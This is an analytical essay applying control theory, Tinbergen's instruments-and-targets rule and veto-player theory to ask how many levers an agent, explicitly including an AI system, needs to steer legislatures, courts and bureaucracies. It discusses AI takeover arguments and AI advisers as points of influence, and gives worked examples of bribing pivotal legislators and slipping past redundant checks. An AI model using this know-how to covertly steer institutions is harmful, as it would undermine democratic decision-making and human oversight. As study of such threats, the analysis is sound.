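# How many points of influence it takes to steer legislatures, courts and bureaucracies

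## What it means to steer an institution

Legislatures, courts and government agencies turn the choices of many people into decisions that bind everyone. An agent steers one of these institutions when it picks an outcome, acts to bring the institution's decisions closer to that outcome, checks the effect and acts again. The agent may be a person, a company, a foreign government or an AI system. Companies also lobby, donors fund candidates, newspapers campaign and ministers press civil servants, but most of this pressure is less demanding than steering because it aims at one bill or ruling and then stops. Political scientists, economists and control engineers have each studied part of the question of how many separate points of influence an agent would need to steer an institution, but they do not all count the same thing.

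The comparison between governing and steering is old. *An Analysis of Congressional Process* (Powell, 1985) sketched a computer model of the US Congress based on the work of the political scientist Karl Deutsch, who pointed out that "government" comes from a Greek root for the steersman's art. Deutsch thought that governments pursue their goals the way a helmsman steers, choosing each turn of the wheel partly from how the ship responded to the last one. He was writing about governments that steer themselves, but the same description fits someone else steering a government.

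### The control loop

Engineers call the helmsman's method feedback. In the definition from *Control principles of complex systems* (Liu and Barabási, 2016), a controller measures the difference between a system's actual and desired output and applies it to the input, which forces the output toward the desired value. The paper's example is the governor on a steam engine. When the engine runs too fast, a pair of spinning balls swings outward and opens a valve, steam escapes, and the engine slows down.

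As a political example, suppose a food producers' association wants an agency to give its members three years, instead of one, to comply with a new labelling rule. Three years is the target. The association observes the agency by reading each draft it publishes and talking to people who attend its meetings. It acts by filing comments, paying for a study of the costs and asking a friendly legislator to write to the head of the agency. The next draft allows eighteen months and cites the cost study, but nobody at the agency mentions the letter. The association then corrects its approach by dropping the letters and paying for a second study, and repeats the loop.

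The association didn't need a theory of how the agency works, only to know how far the current draft was from three years and which way each push moved it. In the passages that Powell quotes, Deutsch says more formally that a goal-seeking system must receive information about its distance from the goal and about how its own actions have changed that distance, and must be able to change its behaviour in response. Knowing the effect of one's own actions is the hard part in politics, because other people are pushing at the same time. The extra six months might have come from a rival group's threat to sue, in which case the money for the second study is wasted.

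### Four goals that need different numbers of levers

A lever is a person, office, outlet or channel through which an agent can change what an institution does. The number of levers an agent needs depends on its goal, and the easiest goal to achieve is keeping the institution from acting.

To block one decision, an agent needs to influence only one veto player. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) defines veto players as the individual or collective actors who must agree before policy can change. They can be established by a constitution, like the president, the House and the Senate in the United States, or arise from politics, like the parties in a West European coalition government. If one of them refuses, the status quo stays unless the rules let others override the refusal.

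Passing a single decision requires the agreement of every veto player. Tsebelis counts one in the United Kingdom or Greece and several in the United States or Italy. He uses the term "winset of the status quo" for the set of policies that all of them would accept in place of the existing one. This set shrinks as veto players become more numerous, as their views grow further apart, and as each becomes more united internally. An agent whose preferred policy lies inside the set may need to influence only the agenda setter, who makes take-it-or-leave-it proposals to the other veto players and can pick the acceptable policy it likes best. If the agent's preferred policy lies outside the set, the agent must first change at least one veto player's mind. Control of the agenda therefore matters less the harder policy is to change, and not at all when no change is possible.

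An agent may also want to shift policy in one direction for years, such as toward lower taxes on average or laxer enforcement. It can lose many individual decisions and still succeed. The control loop matters most for this goal, because officials retire, governments fall and rules come up for revision. The agent has to keep replacing points of influence as it loses them, and it has to notice when policy stops moving in the direction it wants.

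The last goal is to bring about any outcome at will, and only this is controllability in the strict sense. Liu and Barabási call a system controllable if some choice of inputs can drive it from any initial state to any desired final state in finite time. For a legislature, this would mean that the agent could produce any combination of positions across all the members on Monday and a quite different combination a week later. Probably no lobby has ever wanted that much control. Yet the best-known numbers from control theory apply to this goal, so quoting them as the number of people one must win over to capture a parliament confuses the most demanding goal with a much more modest one. Liu and Barabási observe that control within a restricted part of the space of possible states naturally takes fewer directly controlled nodes than control over the whole of it.

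### Signals, levers, reach and cost

The phrase "points of influence" has a second ambiguity, because the number needed depends on whether an agent wants full control or one particular outcome. Suppose two members both follow their party leader's line. An agent that controls only the leader can get two yes votes or two no votes, but not one of each, because the members move together. Liu and Barabási model the same arrangement as a hub with two outer nodes, and find that an input to the hub cannot control the difference between the outer nodes. Full control requires a second, separate input to one of the outer nodes. If the agent only wants two yes votes, controlling the leader is enough.

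In that example, the agent lacked a second independent signal, an influence that it can vary separately from its others. The number of signals can differ greatly from the number of people who receive them. Liu and Barabási call every node that receives an input directly an actuator, and they call it a driver only if it does not share that input with another node. A group that sends the same letter to two hundred legislators has one signal and two hundred actuators. If it writes a different letter to each, and can change any of them without changing the rest, it has two hundred signals.

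So a finding that "one input suffices" may be true of a plan that requires delivering that input to half a parliament. Counting veto players raises the same difficulty. In his earlier article, *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis counted a collective actor as one veto player and treated it as agreeing when a majority of its members agreed. The House of Representatives, which has 435 members, therefore counts as one veto player.

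A lever's reach is the set of decisions it can affect and how strongly it affects them. Two members of the same legislature each cast one vote, but their reach is very different if one of them chairs a committee. *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (Doran 2011) describes how standing committees in the US Congress can block amendments on the floor and dominate the conferences that reconcile House and Senate texts. These powers let a committee stop a chamber majority from moving a bill unacceptably far from what the committee prefers, but they give its members little extra say over subjects outside the committee's own.

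An agent may hold enough levers to reach its target in principle but be unable to apply the pressure needed to get there. Control theorists measure the total size of the inputs as control energy. In politics, the inputs are money, favours, time and the risk of exposure. A plan that uses few levers can require larger total inputs than one that uses many, if each lever has to move a long way.

### How institutions decide, and where the levers are

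Legislators vote on texts that leaders and committees put before them, and a bill normally needs a majority, sometimes a larger share, at each of several stages. Judges decide only the disputes that parties bring to them and must justify each result by the law and earlier rulings. On higher courts a panel votes, and in many countries its reasoning then binds the courts below. Officials in a bureaucracy use powers that a legislature has delegated to them. In the United States, an agency usually makes a new rule by publishing a proposal, taking written comments from the public and issuing a final text, which a court may strike down.

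Tsebelis expects judges and bureaucrats to be more active and more independent of politicians where many veto players make the law hard to change. If he is right, a point of influence inside an agency or a court has more effect in such a country, because the legislature will seldom agree to undo what the agency or court has done. An agent that finds Congress gridlocked would then have reason to try to influence agencies or courts instead.

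Officials have the most direct influence. A judge, a minister or the clerk who sets the calendar can change an outcome personally, though only within the powers of the office. Media outlets have less direct influence but reach voters, legislators and judges all at once. Because an outlet publishes much the same thing to everyone, it sends few independent signals. A donor can send a different signal to each recipient, but the recipient still makes the decision and may take the money and vote the other way.

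Advisory roles carry no vote and are easier to overlook. Legislative staff, expert panels, consultants and, more recently, AI systems that summarise documents or draft text all shape what decision-makers see before they decide. An adviser who chooses which three options reach a minister has some of the agenda setter's power. The adviser also learns early what the minister is inclined to do, so an agent can use the adviser to gather information as well as to influence decisions.

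Any of these levers may fail because somebody else catches the attempt. An institution has redundancy when several bodies or channels can perform the same check. The political scientist Martin Landau brought the idea from engineering into public administration in 1969. He described a pilot who landed safely with a faulty rudder by using other features of the aircraft, and concluded that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system". He also warned that an organisation with only the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) reprints the passage containing this warning.

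A veto player can stop a change because the rules require its consent, whereas a redundant check is one of several that could catch the same fault and may have no power beyond raising the alarm. An agent that wants to slip something past redundant checks must get past all of them. How much protection they give depends on whether their risks of failure are independent, a condition Doran states for aircraft engines. Three auditors who all rely on one database give protection closer to that of one auditor than of three. James Madison made a related point about two-chamber legislatures in the eighteenth century. In a line that Tsebelis quotes, he wrote that the improbability of "sinister combinations" is "in proportion to the dissimilarity of the two bodies".

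### Steering without long-range prediction

One objection is that politics is too unpredictable for anyone to steer. Barak and Edelman (2022) make a version of this argument about AI in *AI will change the world but won't take it over*. Large social systems contain many agents who are hard to predict, so forecasts of them, like weather forecasts, become less accurate further into the future. Beyond some point, even a very able forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They conclude that superior intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-term strategy, and that an AI system with long-term goals would have no insurmountable advantage over people assisted by AI tools built for short-term tasks.

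The premise is plausible, but steering does not depend on long forecasts. In an example that Liu and Barabási take from control textbooks, a person balances a stick upright on one palm. Nobody can predict where the stick will be leaning a minute from now, but the person keeps it up with a single input, the sideways movement of the hand, by watching it lean and moving under it. This is closed-loop control, in which the controller acts, measures the result and corrects. An open-loop controller follows actions fixed in advance, without measuring their results.

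Being unable to predict how a policy will drift does not by itself prevent an agent from steering it. Suppose a policy drifts by one unit each month, up or down with equal chance. An agent that sets its plan at the start and never revises it will typically be about ten units off after a hundred months, because random errors of this sort grow with the square root of time. An agent that sees each month's drift and can fully reverse it is never more than one unit off, even though it forecasts nothing. Real institutions are harder to steer than this, and a full correction every month is a generous assumption.

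One reader of the essay made much the same reply, that an AI system with no edge in long-term planning would stop making elaborate long-term plans and make simple short-term ones. Another, Vanessa Kosoy, objected that not all effects fade over time, because resources and technology accumulate. Barak and Edelman answered that fairly simple rules best capture the predictable part of the future, which leaves a clever planner with little advantage. That may be right for forecasting, but Kosoy's point still has force for an agent that wants to shift policy over years, since allies, money and appointments gained this year are available next year whatever else has happened. Barak and Edelman's argument is sound against intricate plots. An agent that relies on a scheme of twenty moves, each dependent on the one before, should expect it to fail.

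Delay is the main obstacle to steering by feedback. Deutsch, as Powell quotes him, named four quantities that determine whether a goal-seeker succeeds. Load is how far and how fast the target moves, and lag is the time between receiving information and acting on it. More of either lowers the chance of success. Lead is how far ahead the agent can accurately predict the target's position, and more of it raises the chance. Gain is the amount of change each corrective step produces, and more of it helps only up to a point.

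Suppose nine months pass between each shift in the drifting policy above and the correction for it. Nine months of drift are then always uncorrected, and the agent is typically three units off target instead of one at most, even if it keeps track of the pushes it has already set in motion. An agent that doesn't keep track pushes in full every month against errors that its earlier pushes are about to remove. It overshoots, pushes back harder, and ends up further from the target than if it had done nothing. According to FBSwiki's *Introduction*, an online companion to a textbook on feedback, badly used feedback can make a stable system unstable and can also carry measurement errors into the system's behaviour, and a lobby that reacts sharply to every rumour about a draft does both.

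The institution causes part of the lag, and the agent cannot remove that part. If a legislature revises its tax law once a year, an agent can correct course only once a year, however quickly it reads the drafts. The lag also depends on the channel. Deutsch asked how it differs between information that reaches a government more or less "straight from the top" and information that first has to gain acceptance in some social or occupational group. By the same reasoning, an adviser in a minister's office gives a faster loop than a press campaign. Some decisions allow no loop once they are made. The food producers' association could adjust its pressure while the agency was still issuing drafts, but after the final rule it would have to go to court or start again.

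## What control theory says about the number of inputs needed

Feedback lets an agent correct its errors, but it can't make up for having too few inputs. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen worked out the simplest version of this limit in the early 1950s. He modeled an economy as linear equations connecting instruments, which a government sets, to targets, which it wants to bring to particular values. His rule is that a policymaker can reach its targets if it has as many independent instruments as independent targets (Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett, *The theory of economic policy*, 2011). For example, a government with targets for both unemployment and inflation needs at least two instruments, such as taxes and monetary policy (Concise Encyclopedia of Economics).

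A lobby can face the same shortage. A mining company wants an agency to issue permits four months faster without changing the number of inspections, which keep careless competitors out of the market. The company can influence only the agency's director. Each unit of pressure on the director speeds up permits by two months but removes one inspection a year, because the director shifts staff time from inspections to permits. Two units of pressure speed up permits by the desired four months but remove two inspections a year, and no other amount of pressure meets both goals.

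Adding a lever helps only if its effect differs from that of the existing one. If the director's deputy carries out the director's policy, pressure on the deputy also trades two months for one inspection, so the company still has only one independent instrument. The head of the inspectorate can add inspections without slowing permits, and so provides a second independent instrument. Two units of pressure on the director and two on the inspectorate then hit both targets exactly.

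The econometrician Henri Theil later worked out that a policymaker with too few instruments should assign a loss to each missed target and minimise the total. If the mining company minimises the sum of its two squared misses, it applies 1.6 units of pressure to the director, gets permits 3.2 months faster and loses 1.6 inspections. Tinbergen's rule gives the number of instruments an agent needs to hit every target exactly, but an agent with fewer may still get most of what it wants.

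### One input spread over time

Tinbergen's rule in this form leaves out time. An agent that pushes a single lever one way and then the other can reach combinations of outcomes that no constant push could produce.

Control engineers write the simplest system of this kind as dx/dt = Ax + Bu. The vector x lists the state of every member of a network, such as how strongly each of four legislators favours a bill. The matrix A records who influences whom, and how strongly. The matrix B records which members receive the agent's inputs, and u lists those inputs as they change over time. Each member's state changes at a rate equal to the sum of the influences from other members and from the agent.

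In the 1960s the engineer Rudolf Kalman found an exact test for whether such a system is controllable. For a system with N members, the test places the matrices B, AB, A²B and so on up to A^(N−1)B side by side. B shows where the inputs enter directly, AB shows where they reach after one link, and A²B after two. The system is controllable if and only if the combined matrix has rank N, which means that its columns point in N independent directions.

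Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, apply the test to two small networks. One is a chain of four members in which the first influences the second, the second influences the third and the third influences the fourth. If the agent's input goes to the first member and every link has strength one, the four columns are:

- B = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- AB = (0, 1, 0, 0)
- A²B = (0, 0, 1, 0)
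- A³B = (0, 0, 0, 1)

These are four independent directions, so the rank is four and one input controls the whole chain. One input is enough because the members respond in sequence. Suppose the agent steadily pushes the first member up by one unit over a day, then back down at the same rate over the next day. The first member ends where it started, but the second has risen by one unit, because it kept moving while the first was displaced. A longer series of upward and downward pushes can set the third and fourth members as well.

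The other network has a leader and three followers who listen only to the leader. With one input to the leader, B is (1, 0, 0, 0) and AB is (0, 1, 1, 1). The followers influence nobody, so every later column is zero and the rank is two. The agent controls only two quantities, the leader's position and the common movement of the followers. To control all four members, it needs three separate inputs, one to the leader and one to each of any two followers.

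### Counting driver nodes

Kalman's test is hard to use on a large network because it requires the strength of every link. Finding the smallest set of driver nodes by trial and error would also mean testing every combination of members, and a group of 77 people has about 10²³ combinations. Liu and colleagues avoided both problems by using structural controllability, which the engineer C. T. Lin introduced in 1974. This method requires knowing only which links exist. If some choice of link strengths makes the network controllable, almost every choice does.

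They proved that the number of driver nodes depends on the network's maximum matching, which is the largest set of links in which no two start at the same member and no two end at the same member. Roughly, each member can pass control on to one other member. The agent needs to drive only the members that no link in the set points to. In the chain, all three links belong to the set, so the agent drives only the first member. In the leader's network, all three links start at the leader, so only one of them can belong, and the agent must drive the leader and two followers.

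Liu and colleagues computed the number of inputs needed for 37 real networks, including the three below. The last column gives the number after they rewired each network at random, keeping only the numbers of members and links.

| Network | Members | Links | Driver nodes | Driver nodes after random rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of a manufacturing firm | 77 | 2,228 | 1 (1.3%) | 1 (1.3%) |
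| Political blogs | 1,224 | 19,025 | about 436 (35.6%) | about 1 (0.08%) |
| US corporate ownership | 7,253 | 6,726 | about 5,950 (82.0%) | about 3,480 (48.0%) |

The number of links per member and how evenly they are spread explain most of the differences. Dense networks need fewer driver nodes. The firm's employees have an average of 29 outgoing links each, while the ownership network has fewer links than companies. For random networks, Liu and colleagues derived that the share of driver nodes falls roughly as e^(−k/2), where k is the average number of links per member, incoming and outgoing. This gives about 2% of members at eight links each and about 0.25% at twelve. Networks need more driver nodes when some members have many more links than others. The blogs have plenty of links, but these are spread unevenly, and random rewiring removes the unevenness. When Liu and colleagues rewired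 the blog network but kept each blog's numbers of incoming and outgoing links, it still needed 28.5% of its members as driver nodes.

Driver nodes also tend not to be the best-connected members. A member with many incoming links is easy to reach through somebody else, while a member who listens to nobody needs a separate input. A list of driver nodes in a parliament is therefore not a reliable guide to its most powerful people.

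The 82% for corporate ownership is the least useful of these numbers. Nys, van den Heuvel and colleagues (2022), in *Network control by a constrained external agent as a continuous optimization problem*, point out that the model lets each member send only one signal to all its neighbours, so a parent company could only give all its subsidiaries the same instruction. A real parent company can tell one subsidiary to close a plant and another to hire, and a party leader can press one legislator to vote yes and allow another to abstain. An agent that controls such companies or leaders needs far fewer inputs than the model suggests.

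The method also does not check whether anyone could control the nodes it picks. Schoenenberger and Tanase (2017), in *Controlling complex policy problems*, applied it to World Dynamics, a 1971 computer model of world population, capital and pollution. They found that full control required direct influence over 34 of the model's 64 variables, or 53%. Every variable with no incoming links has to be a driver node, meaning one that is controlled directly. One of these variables is the world's land area, which no government can change at will.

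An agent usually has to work with the members it can reach. *Control efficacy of complex networks* (Gao, Wang and Lai, 2016) calculates how much of a network an agent controls from an arbitrary set of members when influence runs both ways. If everyone influences everyone else equally, one input controls only two independent quantities, however large the network is, because the other members all receive the same influence and move as a bloc. If the strengths of the links differ at random, one input controls all of an equally dense network. The single driver node in the manufacturing firm depends on such differences, because an agent can steer people independently only if they respond differently.

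### When one signal is enough

Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2012), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, traced the large numbers of driver nodes to a term missing from the equations. In the model that Liu and colleagues used, a member moves only when somebody pushes it and stays put when the pushing stops. Most real things drift back, and an official whom a lobbyist persuades on Monday may return to the old view by Friday. Cowan and colleagues added a term, −pᵢxᵢ, that pulls each member back toward its resting position at its own speed.

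With this term, one signal is enough to control any network. The term works like a link from each member to itself. No two of these self-links share a starting point or an end point, so they form a complete matching, and the number of driver nodes drops to one. Cowan and colleagues also proved this directly. They attached a single signal to every member, removed all the links between members and gave each member a different rate of return. That system is controllable, so by Lin's theorem almost every system with the same structure is too.

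An agent can use the same messages to move two people by different amounts if their opinions drift back at different rates. For example, two legislators might hear the same messages at the same moments, but a week after any push, the first keeps 90% of the shift and the second only 50%. The agent wants the first legislator to end one unit closer to yes and the second to end unmoved. It pushes both up by 2.5 units, waits a week and then pushes both down by 1.25. The first legislator has kept 2.25 units of the initial push and ends at one, while the second has kept 1.25 and ends at zero. If neither had drifted back, no series of shared messages could have separated them.

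Cowan and colleagues also show that the agent must apply the signal to a set of members from which influence can reach everyone else. For the chain or the leader's network, this is one person. The ownership network has 527 more companies than links, and each company influenced through another needs at least one link of its own, so the agent would have to apply the single signal directly to at least 527 companies.

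The two papers solve different equations, and both are mathematically correct. Cowan and colleagues accept the mathematics of Liu and colleagues, and they describe their own one-signal conclusion as "neither reasonable nor practical" for real networks. They offered it as evidence that structural controllability is the wrong tool for this purpose, since changing one modelling assumption can reduce thousands of driver nodes to one. They also concede that the older model may be reasonable when an agent acts much faster than members drift back. Opinions may hardly drift in the last two days before a vote, but they certainly will over a five-year campaign.

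Both papers count independent signals rather than individual acts such as bribes or phone calls, so a year of daily calls to one committee chair is a single input. The equations also allow inputs of any size and precision, including negative ones, but some real inputs, such as campaign donations, can't be negative.

Tinbergen's rule applies again when the agent wants an outcome to last. Controllability guarantees only that the system can pass through a chosen state, and the system starts to leave that state at once unless it is a natural resting point. Cowan and colleagues note that holding several quantities at chosen values takes at least as many independent inputs as there are quantities. One well-timed signal could in principle get a bill through a legislature, because enough members need to favour it only at the time of the vote. But an agent that wants to keep enforcement lax, tariffs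 high and a rival out of office for ten years is holding three quantities, so it needs at least three independent signals.

### How hard the agent has to push

Nearly every system is controllable, so asking whether a particular one is controllable is less useful than it seems. *Structural Controllability of Large-Scale Hypergraphs* (Pickard, Mao and Chen, 2026) restates an old theorem that every uncontrollable linear system has controllable ones arbitrarily close to it. For example, an agent that pushes two legislators equally cannot separate them if they forget at exactly the same rate, but it can if one keeps 90% of a shift after a week and the other keeps 89%. To move the first by one unit and leave the second where it started, the agent has to push both up by 100 units and, a week later, down by 89. Cowan and colleagues call such systems almost uncontrollable and note that engineers in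 practice treat the states that are hardest to reach as if they were unreachable.

When people respond alike, setting them against each other takes far more control energy than moving them together. Engineers usually calculate this energy by squaring the input at each moment and adding up the squares over the whole period. Separating the 90% legislator from the 89% one takes about 18,000 times as much energy as moving both up by one unit, which takes a single push of one.

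Distance also increases the input needed. In a chain where each link passes on a tenth of what it receives, moving the fourth member by one unit takes an input of 1,000 to the first, which becomes 100 at the second and ten at the third. An official who suddenly moved a hundred times as far as anyone intended would attract attention. Influencing more members directly shortens the distances. In a chain of twelve with the same weak links, the largest input needed to move any one member by one unit falls quickly as the agent adds evenly spaced points of influence.

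| Members driven directly | Largest input needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000,000,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 100 |
| 6 | 10 |
| 12 | 1 |

General networks follow a similar pattern. According to *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015), the preprint of Liu and Barabási's review, the energy needed to steer a network in the hardest direction grows as e^(N/D), where N is the number of members and D the number of driver nodes. In a body of 400 members, 100 driver nodes give a factor of about 55, 40 give about 22,000, and ten give more than 10¹⁷. If the agent drives every member, the energy grows more slowly than the size of the network, and there is no significant energy barrier to control, according to the review. The exact factors mean little for a parliament, because its members don't behave according to linear equations. But steering a parliament through fewer members probably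 also takes much more effort, because influence that passes through many people usually weakens on the way.

The direction that takes the most energy matters most to an agent that wants to be able to reach any state. *Energy cost for controlling complex networks* (2018) makes this point about the upper bound on energy, which dominates the energy needed to reach an arbitrary final state. An agent with one goal may need less, if that goal lies in a direction that takes little energy. Moving faster also takes more energy. Yan and colleagues found in *Controlling complex networks* (2012) that the energy follows different rules before and after a characteristic time. In Liu and Barabási's account, allowing more time reduces the energy needed, but only up to a point.

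An agent can save much more energy by targeting fewer members. Under this approach, which engineers call target control, the other members may end up in any state. *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks* (2016) reports simulations in which the logarithm of the maximum energy rose linearly with the share of members targeted, so each extra tenth of the membership multiplied the energy by about the same factor. If targeting everyone takes a million times as much energy as targeting almost no one, then targeting half takes only a thousand times as much. The factor was larger when the agent had less time. A review, *Controlling network dynamics* (2020), likewise describes energy savings of several orders of magnitude.

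Most political goals are of the kind that needs fewer inputs. A lobby trying to pass a bill in a 101-member chamber needs 51 yes votes, which can come from any of the members. In Tinbergen's terms, it has one target, the number of yes votes, so one independent instrument will do if it is strong enough.

Nys and colleagues go furthest toward a realistic version of the problem. In their model, an outside agent buys shares in companies, and its control passes down chains of ownership, shrinking at each step in proportion to the stake. A computer searches for the purchases that minimize the shortfall in control over a chosen set of companies, plus a penalty for the cost of the shares. The researcher can set a budget and rule some companies out of reach. They used the method to study how exposed Britain's biotech research sector is to hostile takeovers. It produces a list of stakes to buy and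 their cost, which is closer to what an agent would want to know than a count of driver nodes. But the data it needs hardly exist for politics, since company filings report shareholdings while nobody publishes how much one legislator sways another.

### Thresholds and incomplete maps

Liu and Barabási write that control normally requires an accurate map of who affects whom, a description of how the effects work, and precise values for their strength. They add that most complex systems lack at least one. When they wrote, maps of protein interactions in human cells covered less than 20% of the possible pairs, even though biologists had studied these cells intensively. An outsider's map of who listens to whom in a ministry is unlikely to be better. Feedback makes up for some of this ignorance, because the agent can try a push and see what happens. But a plan that relies on separating people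 who respond almost identically needs more precision than trial and error can give.

Linear equations also assume that twice the pressure produces twice the effect. This is often a fair approximation for small changes around a balance, such as the movements of a stick that is nearly upright, but a vote changes only when a legislator crosses a threshold. A legislator who goes from fiercely opposed to mildly opposed still votes no, so one lobby can soften forty opponents without gaining a vote, while another can win by slightly moving two waverers. A count of driver nodes doesn't account for these thresholds.

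Pickard and colleagues extended structural controllability beyond the linear case to group interactions, in which a member responds to the product of several other members' states. For example, if a committee member moves only when three colleagues have all moved, influencing just two of them doesn't move that member. Their method finds sets of driver nodes in networks with thousands of members. But it still assumes smooth responses, so it doesn't cover a bill that fails by one vote.

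### People who adapt

People also change their behaviour when they expect someone to steer them. The economist Robert Lucas made this objection to Tinbergen's approach in 1976. A central bank may try to raise employment by letting prices rise faster than workers expect. Once unions see the pattern, they demand higher wages in advance, so prices rise but employment doesn't. Lucas concluded that a policymaker can't treat the economy as a fixed set of equations, because the equations change with the policy.

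Acocella and colleagues accept the objection but deny that it rules out control in general. In their models, a patient policymaker who makes credible announcements can sometimes reach more targets than it has instruments, because people look ahead and start adjusting before it acts. Similarly, a powerful industry can change a draft rule without suing if the agency softens the rule in expectation of a lawsuit. A covert agent gets less of this benefit because it can't make announcements. Expectations can also reduce its influence, since officials may start to discount a consultant's advice if they suspect someone is paying for it.

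Surprises also limit control, even unintended ones. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, argued in the 1950s that a controller needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it faces. He called this the law of requisite variety. Suppose a controller faces twelve possible disturbances, each of which leads to a different outcome under any given response. With three responses, it can narrow the outcomes to four at best, and it needs twelve responses to guarantee a single outcome. The law concerns the number of distinct responses, which can differ from the number of levers. One lever with ten settings provides ten responses, while three on/off levers provide eight.

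*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats requisite variety as one of four conditions for being in control. The other three are the ability to set goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and enough agreement between the goals of the parts and those of the whole. In the paper, a controller's variety includes how often it can act and whether it uses the power it has. The condition about agreement between goals matters greatly in political steering because the agent has to act through people. A bought official may keep the money and pursue other ends, which gives the agent another disturbance to deal with instead of another response it can use.

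### Rivals steering toward different targets

Some disturbances come from other agents who want the opposite result. *Tinbergen and Theil Meet Nash* (Di Bartolomeo and Acocella, 2005) applies Tinbergen's rule to games with any number of players, and *Dynamic Controllability with Overlapping targets* (Di Bartolomeo, Acocella and Hughes Hallett, 2005) extends it to games played over time. Their main result is that if exactly one player has enough independent instruments for its targets, rivals who want different values for those targets can't move them. If two such players want different values for the same target, the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of policies at which both would stop adjusting.

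For example, the food producers' association wants three years to comply with a labelling rule instead of one, while a consumer group wants to keep the period at one year. Each unit of pressure lengthens or shortens the period by one year, depending on which side applies it. The association cares only about the period, so its one instrument is enough for its one target. The consumer group cares equally about the period and its own spending, so it has one instrument for two targets. Its best choice is to push back half as hard as the association pushes. They settle at four units of pressure from the association and two from the consumer group, which makes the period exactly three years. The consumer group's opposition doubles the association's costs but does not change the period.

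If the consumer group also ignores its costs, each side answers every push with a bigger one, and neither can stop while the other gets its way. Acocella and colleagues compare such conflicts between countries to economic warfare. The conflict can end if a player gives up an instrument, or if the players want the same thing, though they then still have to agree on how to divide the work. Players whose targets only partly overlap can sometimes act as an unspoken coalition, if together they have enough instruments for all their targets. An agent may therefore need fewer instruments of its own when other groups happen to be working toward the same targets.

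Real lobbies, and rivals bidding for the same votes, care how much they spend. Acocella and colleagues warn that this changes the results, because spending becomes one more target and no player then has enough instruments to control the system. If the association and the consumer group both give equal weight to their spending and the date, the association applies one and a third units of pressure and the consumer group applies two-thirds. The companies get one year and eight months. Without opposition, the association would have stopped at two years, because the third year wasn't worth the extra pressure.

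## How many decision-makers the rules require

The equations of control theory leave out voting rules. Constitutions and rules of procedure set the number of people who must agree before a decision takes effect, so an agent that wants one bill or one ruling can find that number without a map of who influences whom. It still has to find out what each decision-maker wants, because many may already agree with it.

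### Why another veto player never makes change easier

In Tsebelis's theory, each veto player has an ideal policy and prefers policies closer to it. Suppose three veto players must all agree to change a tax rate of 36%, and their ideal rates are 20%, 25% and 30%. The player who wants 30% will accept any rate between 24% and 36%, because 24% is as far below 30% as 36% is above it. The player who wants 25% will go down to 14%, and the one who wants 20% will go down to 4%. All three prefer any rate between 24% and 36% to the present one, so that range is the winset of the status quo.

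Tsebelis shows in *Decision Making in Political Systems* that a fourth veto player can't enlarge the winset, because any policy that all four players prefer to the status quo is one the original three also prefer. A fourth player who wants 33% would reject anything below 30%, which halves the range. One who wants 27% would accept anything down to 18%, leaving the range unchanged. Tsebelis calls a veto player who doesn't change the range absorbed.

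Absorption also happens when several issues are at stake. On a map of the players' ideal policies, a line halfway between the status quo and a proposal separates the players who prefer the status quo from those who prefer the proposal. If all the other players are on the proposal's side, so is anyone whose ideal policy lies among theirs. A second chamber full of moderates may therefore have a formal veto without ever being the reason a bill fails.

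An agent that wants to cut the tax rate from 36% to 22% needs to persuade only the player who wants 30%, whose preferred rate must fall to just under 29%. The players who want 20% and 25% already prefer 22% to 36%. An agent that wants to stop any tax cut could bribe any veto player, including the absorbed player who wants 27%, because each of them can refuse. Extra veto players therefore give a blocking agent more people to try, even when they don't make a law harder to pass.

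If the tax rate were 26% instead of 36%, no change could pass. The player who wants 30% would reject a cut, and the player who wants 20% would reject a rise. The rates from 20% to 30% form the unanimity core, the set of policies that the veto players can't all agree to replace. Inside the core, an agent can change an official's mind without changing policy. In Tsebelis's two-issue example, one of three veto players adopts a new position, but policy stays the same because the other two would accept only changes that the first still rejects. Policy can change only after someone with quite different views replaces that player.

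In 2013, Anthony McGann and Michael Latner disputed how Tsebelis counts veto players, arguing that the parties in a coalition government do not always qualify. They found no confirmation that policy is harder to change in countries with broad coalitions.

### The US Congress with every seat filled

US senators who oppose a bill can usually prolong debate on it until 60 of the 100 senators vote for cloture, which ends the debate. If the president vetoes the bill, two-thirds of each chamber can override the veto. With all 435 representatives and 100 senators voting, these are the smallest groups that can pass or stop a contested law:

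| Goal | Smallest group that is enough |
|---|---|
| Pass the law | 218 representatives, 60 senators and the president |
| Pass it over a veto | 290 representatives and 67 senators |
| Block it in the House | 218 representatives |
| Block it in the Senate | 41 senators |
| Block it by veto | The president, with either 34 senators or 146 representatives |

Passing an ordinary law takes 279 people, and as few as 35 can block it. The Senate's 60-vote threshold doesn't apply to certain budget bills or to nominations, which need only a simple majority. Senate majorities removed the threshold for nominations in 2013 and 2017, and a determined enough majority could do the same for ordinary laws.

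An agent has to win over only enough people to bring a bill's existing support up to the 279 it needs. If 214 representatives, 57 senators and the president already favour the bill, the agent needs four more representatives and three more senators, seven people in all. An opponent who already has 39 senators needs only two more to block it. In Peru in 2000, the president's intelligence chief turned a minority in Congress into a majority by bribing a small number of opposition members.

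Existing supporters can also block the bill. If exactly 60 senators back it, each is a pivotal member, whose vote decides the outcome given how the others vote. Each may therefore demand something in return for not blocking the bill. This hold-up power increases the concessions needed to secure the last votes. No single senator has this power when 61 support the bill.

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel worked out in the 1990s which members are pivotal. The 100 senators can be ranked from the one who wants the least public spending to the one who wants the most. If the president wants high spending, a bill to raise it draws its 60 votes from the high end of the ranking, so it needs the 41st senator from the low end. A bill to cut spending has to survive a veto, so it draws 67 votes from the low end and needs the 67th senator. If current spending lies between the levels these two senators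 want, it doesn't change. Krehbiel used this range to explain why deadlock often continues even when one party holds both chambers and the presidency.

A pivotal senator can decide whether a particular bill passes, but can't move policy much beyond what senators with similar views will accept. Suppose an agent wants spending to rise and turns the 41st senator into an enthusiast for it. The bill now depends on the 42nd senator instead. If the 41st wanted to spend $500 billion and the 42nd wants to spend $503 billion, the agent has raised the limit by only $3 billion and must win over another senator for the next small increase.

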